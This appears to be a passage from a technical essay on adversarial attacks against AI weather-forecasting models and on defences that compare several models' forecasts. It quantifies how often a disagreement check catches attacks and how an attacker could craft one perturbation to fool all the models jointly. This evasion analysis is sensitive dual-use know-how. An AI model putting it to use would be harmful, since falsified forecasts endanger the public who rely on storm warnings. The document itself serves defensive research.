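
Existing models allow some first tests that need little compute. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of learned weather and climate models, requires participants to train their AI components only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Exchanging perturbations between these models would show the effect of architecture with the training data fixed. Aurora could be a receiver with broader training, since *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) describes pretraining it on many datasets. But these include ERA5, so transfer to Aurora couldn't rule out an error inherited from ERA5.

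A decisive test needs new networks that differ in one respect at a time. The smallest version would use a graph network trained on ERA5 as the source, with four other networks and one physics-based model, ICON, as receivers. All the networks would use the same coarse grid, variables, input times and loss function, so nothing would be lost in converting initial conditions between them. Two of the receiving networks would train on MERRA-2, which NASA produced with its own model.

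| Cause of transfer | Graph network, ERA5, new random start | Transformer, ERA5 | Graph network, MERRA-2 | Transformer, MERRA-2 | ICON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sensitivity | High | High | High | High | High |
| Errors inherited from ERA5 | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Similar tasks and losses | High | High | High | High | Low |
| Shared architecture | High | Low | High | Low | Low |
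| None: fault of one set of weights | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Several causes probably act together, so the sizes of the ratios matter more than whether each is high or low. Suppose the transfer ratios, from left to right, are 80%, 45%, 75%, 40% and 30%. Retraining the same design would lower the ratio by 20 percentage points, the part of the effect specific to one set of weights. Also changing the architecture would lower it by another 35 points, while changing the data instead would lower it by only 5. From the most different network to ICON, the ratio would fall by 10 points. The remaining 30% would be the best estimate of a real sensitivity, though possibly too low, because conversion to ICON's levels and variables removes some of the effect.

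For each date, the experiment needs a targeted adversarial perturbation, an error-reducing one and a random one of the same size and texture. All three should be larger than about a tenth of the analysis error, because ICON amplifies smaller disturbances of any kind. Two-day forecasts would keep the response closer to linear. If the ratio's standard deviation across dates were 30 percentage points, 36 well-separated dates would give a standard error of 5 points. That would be enough to detect the architecture effect in the example, but probably not the data effect.

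MERRA-2 isn't fully independent of ERA5, because both use many of the same observations. An error in those observations could reach all the networks, and the resulting transfer could be mistaken for an effect of their similar tasks. Also computing the cosines between the networks' gradients would separate agreement between the gradients from differences in overall sensitivity.

Adding the IFS would show whether some of the transfer comes from IFS errors passed on through ERA5. If so, perturbations from ERA5-trained networks should work better in the IFS than in ICON, while those from MERRA-2-trained networks should not. Each source network would require 144 two-day IFS forecasts, with one control and three perturbed forecasts for each of the 36 dates. At about seven minutes each, these would take roughly 17 hours at full resolution on the 64-node system described earlier.

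## Comparing several models as a defence

A weather service can benefit from incomplete transfer without knowing its cause. If a perturbation changes one model's forecast much more than another's, a forecaster who compares the two may notice the discrepancy. No published experiment appears to have tested this defence on tampered weather inputs, so any estimate of its value has to be based on the transfer results so far and on how much models disagree on ordinary days.

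### The disagreement check

The simplest version runs two models from the same analysis and takes the difference between their forecasts at each place and lead time. Models disagree more in some places than in others, and more on day seven than on day one, so the service needs to compare each difference with past ones. If F_A and F_B are the two forecasts, the score is

z = (F_A − F_B − m) / s,

where m is the average past difference for that place, season and lead time, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. A large z, positive or negative, sends the case to a forecaster.

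Without this scaling, the check would flag known model biases every day. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, for instance, describes a systematic, noise-like bias in GenCast and similar models at the mesoscale, the range of sizes between single thunderstorms and large weather systems.

In an invented example, two models' temperature forecasts for a city usually differ by 2 °C, with no average bias. An attack raises the first model's forecast by 10 °C. If 20% of the effect transfers, the second forecast rises by 2 °C and the gap is 8 °C, or four times normal. A check that flags gaps above three times normal would detect the attack. If 80% transfers, the gap is 2 °C and the check would miss it.

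These figures assume that the models would agree exactly without the attack. In practice, they would still differ, and these differences widen or narrow the gap that the attack creates. If the differences follow a Gaussian distribution, the check catches the attack 84% of the time at 20% transfer and about 2% of the time at 80% transfer.

More generally, an attack that moves the source model by a, with transfer ratio T, leaves a gap of (1 − T)a. The check catches half of such attacks when

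a = 3s / (1 − T).

With s = 2 °C, that is 7.5 °C at 20% transfer and 30 °C at 80%. At 80% transfer, a change of 24.6 °C, the average that Imgrund and colleagues achieved in GenCast, would go undetected about 70% of the time.

The check should be most sensitive at short lead times, when models that share an analysis have had little time to diverge, so an attack aimed at day two should be easier to detect than one aimed at day five. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) describes ensembles made by slightly altering a network's weights, in which forecasts from one shared analysis spread too little at first. Separately built models differ more than altered copies of one network, but they also start from the same state.

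Comparing forecasts can also expose tampering that happens after a model has run. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) considers an attacker who alters a learned model's output before another program uses it to predict a cyclone's track. The alteration doesn't affect other models, so all of it appears in the difference between their forecasts and the altered one.

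### False alarms

If the differences are Gaussian, z falls outside ±3 0.27% of the time. At 10,000 independent sites, that gives about 27 false alarms per forecast. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The table continues the example with an attack that shifts the first model's forecast by 10 °C.

| Threshold | False alarms per forecast at 10,000 sites | Attacks caught at 20% transfer | Attacks caught at 80% transfer |
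|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 84% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.006 | 16% | Almost none |

Because attacks are presumably rare, almost every alarm will be false. Even if an attacker tampered with one forecast in 1,000, which is surely an overestimate, a threshold of three would produce 27,000 false alarms per 1,000 forecasts and, on average, fewer than one real alarm. Forecasters can use an alarm to decide where to look, but it is very weak evidence of an attack.

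Disagreements between models are correlated across real sites. If two models place a front differently, they disagree at every town along it. This correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but one forecast may produce none and the next several hundred. Forecasters can treat each cluster as one event, which is more manageable than checking every alarm separately.

Forecasters could also consult a physics-based model only when a learned model forecasts an extreme event, but Imgrund and colleagues give two reasons why this isn't enough. First, if an attack hides a real storm, the learned model forecasts nothing unusual, so nobody consults the other model. Second, when the models disagree, forecasters still can't tell whether someone has tampered with the input, because learned models sometimes forecast real extremes earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones.

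The first objection applies only if the second model runs on demand. A service that always runs both can raise an alarm when either forecasts an extreme, and would then catch the storm that the attack had hidden. The second objection is harder to answer, because a service that dismissed every storm found only by its learned model would lose some of the early warnings it adopted the model to get.

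Comparing successive forecasts may help detect tampering. Imgrund and colleagues point out that services keep issuing new forecasts, so an attacker has to keep tampering until someone acts on the false one. If the attacker alters only one analysis, the false storm may appear in one run and vanish from the next, but forecasts also jump between runs without tampering. Imgrund and colleagues also suggest that a sustained attack could use smaller changes, because data assimilation carries the influence of earlier observations forward.

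### Why extreme weather is the hardest case

Models disagree most when the weather is changing quickly, so a single Gaussian distribution is a poor description of their differences. Suppose that the standard deviation is 1.5 °C in 95% of cases and 6 °C in the other 5%, when a storm or front is nearby. Over all cases it is still about 2 °C:

√(0.95 × 1.5² + 0.05 × 6²) ≈ 2.

A fixed threshold of 6 °C now gives about 159 false alarms at 10,000 sites instead of 27, nearly all of them in unsettled weather.

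The service could use a different s for each kind of weather, perhaps based on the spread of its ensemble. In settled weather, the threshold would fall to 4.5 °C, and the check would catch 99% of attacks that opened an 8 °C gap. In unsettled weather, the threshold would rise to 18 °C, and the check would catch only about 5% of them. The check would therefore work well against attacks that invent a heatwave or storm in calm weather, but badly against attacks that strengthen, weaken or move a real one.

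Ueyama and colleagues' rain experiment shows how comparing models could fail to reveal an attack. If GenCast and GraphCast had both forecast 40 mm without the adversarial perturbations, the perturbations would have cut GenCast's forecast to 2 mm and GraphCast's to about 21 mm. Two models can easily differ by 19 mm in a small area of very heavy rain without any tampering, so the difference might well not have raised suspicion.

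Record-breaking weather adds another difficulty when comparing a learned model with a physics-based one. According to Mother Jones' *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026), a study published in April 2026 found that learned models underperform on record-breaking events and tend to forecast something closer to past weather. Physics-based models don't have this problem. An attacker who hid a record heatwave from the AIFS but not from the IFS would produce the kind of disagreement that forecasters already expect. Forecasters who trusted the IFS in such cases could still be protected, whatever caused the disagreement.

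Differences in position also cause false alarms. If two models forecast the same hurricane but place it 200 km apart, their forecast winds at a coastal city may differ by tens of metres per second. Comparing the storm's track and central pressure, instead of values at fixed points, would avoid many of these alarms. It would also make the check more relevant to attacks that move the storm, as the one on the Katrina forecast did.

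### Attacks on several models at once

In the attacks considered so far, the attacker computes the perturbation for one model and does not control its effect on the others. An attacker with access to several models could instead look for one perturbation that shifts all their forecasts in the same direction by the same amount. The gap between the forecasts would then stay close to normal, however large the false signal.

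For small perturbations, the angle between the models' gradients determines how much this costs the attacker. Suppose that there are K models, all equally sensitive, and that each pair of gradients has the same cosine c. The largest effect that a perturbation of fixed size can have on all of them at once, as a fraction of its largest possible effect on one model, is

√((1 + (K − 1)c) / K).

| Number of models | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.8 |
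|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 81% | 95% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% | 92% |
| 10 | 32% | 61% | 91% |

If the cosine between two models' gradients is 0.3, an attack computed for the first alone would have only 30% of its effect in the second, so comparing their forecasts would reveal a large attack. The best joint attack would have 81% of the single-model effect in each, so the comparison would not reveal it. Adding more models with similar gradients hardly helps. At a cosine of 0.8, using ten models reduces the attack's effect by only 9%.

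In a white paper for ECMWF, Mahendran and colleagues argue for using several models because an attacker would then have to find a change that affects all or most of them, and sometimes no such change would be small enough to pass for natural noise. They also suggest that a wider spread among the forecasts might signal low confidence. They report no experiment on either point.

The table supports their argument if the models respond differently. An attack would have to be about 3.2 times as large to regain its full effect against ten models with unrelated gradients. Imgrund and colleagues' perturbation would grow from about 0.07 to 0.22 times the background error, and the added noise would rise from 0.25% to 2.4%. If the cosine between the models' gradients were 0.3, the added noise would reach only about 0.7%. Mahendran and colleagues describe an ensemble of models with similar decision boundaries,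 meaning the points at which a forecast becomes an extreme event. Similar models would give the least protection.

The attacker's other obstacle is getting access to the models, especially if the comparison includes the IFS. A service could make this harder by including a privately fine-tuned network. Mahendran and colleagues acknowledge that publishing details of a model can help attackers, but meteorology depends heavily on open models and data. Secrecy also offers limited protection, since Vonich and Hakim's gated search found perturbations that reduced errors in both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather using only forecasts from Pangu-Weather.

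Research on other kinds of network gives a rough idea of which models to combine. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tests networks that detect changes in land cover between satellite images. Most perturbations lost most of their effect in a different network. The strongest transfer, from CPGNet to BGSNet, scored 26.6%, and the reverse scored 12.8%. These two networks share an encoder, the part that turns an image into internal values. Perturbations transferred less between most unrelated pairs. A set of weather models with different architectures should therefore be harder to fool with an attack on just one of them.

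Transfer was also limited in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026). On one dataset, four standard attacks computed for one forecasting network raised the squared error of three others by about 4% to 6% on average. The paper's own method transferred better for almost every pair of models.

Neither result applies to an attacker who plans for several models from the start. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites work by Xu and Ghamisi on "universal" adversarial examples for satellite images, which exploit weaknesses that many networks share. In image classification, combinations of weak defences have often failed once attackers targeted the whole combination.

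### When every model is right to respond

If a perturbation exploits a real sensitivity of the atmosphere, every good model should respond to it in much the same way. Comparing forecasts that start from the same altered analysis therefore cannot expose the perturbation. Only checking the analysis or the observations can.

ECMWF already checks observations continuously, mainly to find faulty instruments. *Behind every forecast* (2026) explains that the centre compares each measurement with its latest short forecast for that time and place. The centre uses the difference, called a background departure, to spot individual anomalies and to compile statistics by instrument, data type and area.

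These statistics are good at finding a uniform error. Suppose a satellite's departures vary by 1 °C and someone adds 0.1 °C to every reading. If the errors are independent, the average of 10,000 departures is uncertain by only 0.01 °C, so the shift is ten times the uncertainty. An adversarial pattern is harder to find because it raises some values and lowers others. In a region where all 400 readings are shifted the same way, the average is uncertain by 0.05 °C, so a 0.1 °C shift is only twice the uncertainty.

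The short forecast also depends on earlier observations, so if an attacker tampers with the data for days, the forecast may drift towards the false values and the departures would shrink.

Other instruments provide a more independent comparison. An attacker who controls one satellite can't change what a weather balloon measures in the same air. Mahendran and colleagues recommend comparing stations with their surroundings, comparing the global state with earlier ones, and testing whether the overall distribution of the data has shifted. Such checks need enough independent measurements. Mother Jones cites reports that staff cuts have forced the US National Weather Service to scale back balloon launches, though a spokesperson for the service says there is still a wealth of data.

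Another option is an anomaly detector trained on clean past observations, which *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* assumes the defender uses. Imgrund and colleagues warn that such a detector may flag real extremes, which are also unusual. Their test for added noise caught only about 3.1% of their wind attacks. They suggest using only trusted data in safety-critical settings such as military operations, and accepting some loss of accuracy. Mahendran and colleagues also prioritise securing the data sources, because attackers can evade monitoring, and retraining models on attacked inputs may make their forecasts worse.

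### How independent the models are

A second forecast is more useful when it shares less of the process that produced the first. The table compares four combinations.

| Models compared | What differs | What they still share | Tampering that the comparison could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several ERA5-trained models, one analysis | Weights and usually architecture | Analysis, observations and training data | A perturbation that exploits one network |
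| AIFS and IFS, one analysis | Forecasting method | Analysis and observations | A perturbation that exploits learned models |
| ECMWF and NOAA systems, each with its own analysis | Assimilation and forecasting model | Much of the global observing system | A change to one centre's finished analysis |
| AI-DOP and IFS | AI-DOP uses no analysis, and no reanalysis in training | Observations from the same ECMWF repository | A change to the finished analysis, or false observations that affect the two systems differently |

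Combining several ERA5-trained models needs the least computing power, but these models are also the least independent of one another, and their developers increasingly work together. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* describes a project in which ECMWF and 17 national weather services jointly develop methods and common standards. This saves effort but may leave European services with models that have the same weaknesses.

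Separate analyses make a bigger difference. If an attacker alters ECMWF's finished analysis, NOAA's analysis doesn't contain the change, so its forecast moves by nothing at all. The usual gap is larger, however, because the two centres start from different states. In the temperature example, suppose that the models' own differences have a standard deviation of 2 °C and the differences due to the analyses add an independent 1.5 °C. The total is

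√(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 °C.

If the second model starts from a separate, unaltered analysis, an attack that moves ECMWF's forecast by 10 °C opens a gap between the two forecasts four times the usual 2.5 °C. If both models had started from the altered analysis and half the effect had transferred, the gap would have been 5 °C, only 2.5 times the 2 °C that is usual when they share an analysis.

Comparing the two analyses directly would work less well. The perturbation may be less than a tenth of the typical background error and would be indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between centres. Running the forecast makes the tampering visible because the attacker designed the perturbation to grow.

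A service can also swap analyses to narrow down the cause. Learned models take about a minute to run, so ECMWF could run one twice, once from its own analysis and once from NOAA's, then compare the results with the IFS and with NOAA's physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS). The table gives invented temperature forecasts for a city where all the models would normally predict 20 °C.

| Cause | Learned model, ECMWF analysis | Learned model, NOAA analysis | IFS, ECMWF analysis | GFS, NOAA analysis |
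|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on ECMWF's analysis, 20% transfer to the IFS | 30 °C | 20 °C | 22 °C | 20 °C |
| Fault in the learned model, no tampering | 30 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Attack on ECMWF's analysis, full transfer to the IFS | 30 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C |
| Real heat that only ECMWF's analysis captures | 30 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C |

The last two rows are identical. A forecaster who sees that pattern can tell that it comes from the analysis, but needs the observations to find out whether the analysis is wrong.

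An attacker who alters observations before either centre receives them may affect both analyses. According to *Behind every forecast*, many forecasting centres use the same global observing system and regularly compare their monitoring statistics to separate local processing problems from anomalies that affect everyone. In these comparisons, data altered inside one centre should therefore look different from data altered on a satellite, even if neither centre suspects an attack. Altered satellite data could still move both forecasts, although the errors in the two analyses would differ because each centre selects and weights observations in its own way.

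### Forecasts made directly from observations

AI-DOP, ECMWF's prototype that forecasts directly from observations, has been running in real time since late 2026. It doesn't start from an IFS analysis and wasn't trained on a reanalysis such as ERA5, so altering the finished analysis can't affect it. ECMWF runs two versions every day, with grid spacings of about 100 km and about 30 km.

AI-DOP's observations are less separate, because the system that collects and processes data for 4D-Var also supplies AI-DOP, and both draw on the same repository. AI-DOP currently uses microwave and infrared soundings from satellites, radar measurements of winds over the sea, and measurements of how the atmosphere bends satellite navigation signals. It also uses reports from land stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft, and winds inferred from the movement of clouds and water vapour. False data in the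 shared repository could cause errors in both AI-DOP and IFS forecasts.

Even so, the same false observation may move one forecast more than the other, because only the IFS weighs it against a physics-based forecast. AI-DOP also uses only some of the available data. It doesn't yet use data from microwave imagers, for example, so false readings from one could reach the IFS but not AI-DOP, and the difference between the two forecasts would reveal them. ECMWF plans to add these instruments soon, which should improve AI-DOP's forecasts but will make them less independent of the IFS.

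AI-DOP isn't wholly separate from the AIFS either, because it is a version of it with the same kind of architecture. Imgrund and colleagues warn that networks that take observations directly would let an attacker compute gradients for individual measurements without working through data assimilation. AI-DOP could therefore be a useful check on the IFS but also be an easier target.

The usual gap may also be large for some kinds of weather. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* describes a reconstruction of past weather on a grid of about 112 km, made with AIFS-DOP, a version of the AIFS trained on observations. The reconstruction's upper-level winds were nearly as accurate as ERA5's at the same resolution, but it had less small-scale energy, was too humid in dry regions and made hurricanes too weak. If the real-time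 system has similar weaknesses, a comparison with the IFS would work better for the large-scale flow than for humidity or hurricane winds.

### What ECMWF and NOAA run side by side

ECMWF runs the IFS, the AIFS and AI-DOP side by side, so it has most of what it needs for the disagreement check. But it lost four learned models from outside the AIFS family when it ended its experimental runs in May 2026. A third or fourth model is useful because when only two forecasts disagree, you can't tell from the disagreement which one is wrong. With three, the median stays close to normal if an attack moves only one.

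*The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes NOAA's learned model as an emulator of the GFS. According to Carrier Management (2026), NOAA's Hybrid Global Ensemble Forecast System (HGEFS) has 31 learned and 31 physics-based members, and the learned ensemble uses 9% of the computing resources of the physics-based one. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that HGEFS outperformed both ensembles in initial tests, but those tests measured ordinary forecast accuracy, not resistance to tampering.

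Combining the ensembles limits the effect of an attack on the learned members. If all 31 learned members forecast a false storm and none of the others do, the HGEFS probability of the storm is 50% instead of 100%, which could still be enough for a warning.

It can also hide the disagreement. Suppose that an attack raises the learned members' temperatures by 10 °C and the physics-based members' by 2 °C, and that each half has a standard deviation of 3 °C. The combined average rises by 6 °C, and the combined standard deviation is

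√(3² + 4²) = 5 °C,

because each half's average lies 4 °C from the combined one. Someone who sees only those two numbers would conclude that the forecast is warm and uncertain. Someone who compares the halves would see two groups 8 °C apart. To use the HGEFS as a defence, forecasters would have to look at its two halves separately. Because the halves share their initial conditions, the comparison could still miss an altered analysis that moved them equally.

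ECMWF or NOAA could test the check on past forecasts by adding known adversarial perturbations to archived analyses and running the models they already use. They would then count how many attacks the check flags and how many untouched forecasts it flags by mistake. The dates should include real storms and record heat, since averages over quiet days would make the check look better than it is. The test should also include several kinds of attack, some of them computed against all the models at once. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026), networks trained to resist one kind of attack sometimes did worse than undefended networks against another. A threshold chosen to catch one kind of false storm could likewise do poorly against other kinds.
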